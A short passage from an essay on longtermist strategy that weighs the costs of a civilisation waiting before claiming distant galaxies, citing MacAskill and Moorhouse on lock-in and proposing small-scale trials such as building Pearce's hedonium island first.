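Waiting also has drawbacks. As the universe expands, more galaxies move out of reach, and a less patient rival may take those that remain. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that evolutionary pressures, rather than deliberate choices, may shape the future, and that false but catchy ideas may spread. Early decisions could also restrict what later generations can choose. A civilisation that wants time to think therefore needs ways to keep its options open, but those safeguards may also be hard to change.

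MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that more time may not produce agreement, even among hedonists. People could still use the time to improve their designs and negotiate, but they would have less reason to expect to find a single best future by waiting.

While it remains unsure, the civilisation could still claim distant galaxies without converting them, or test hedonium on a small scale. If a pluralist can get 99% of the possible value from 1% of the resources, building Pearce's island first would reduce the value available to a hedonist by at most 1%. The people living there could then continue the argument, with the other 99% of the matter still available for whatever they decided.
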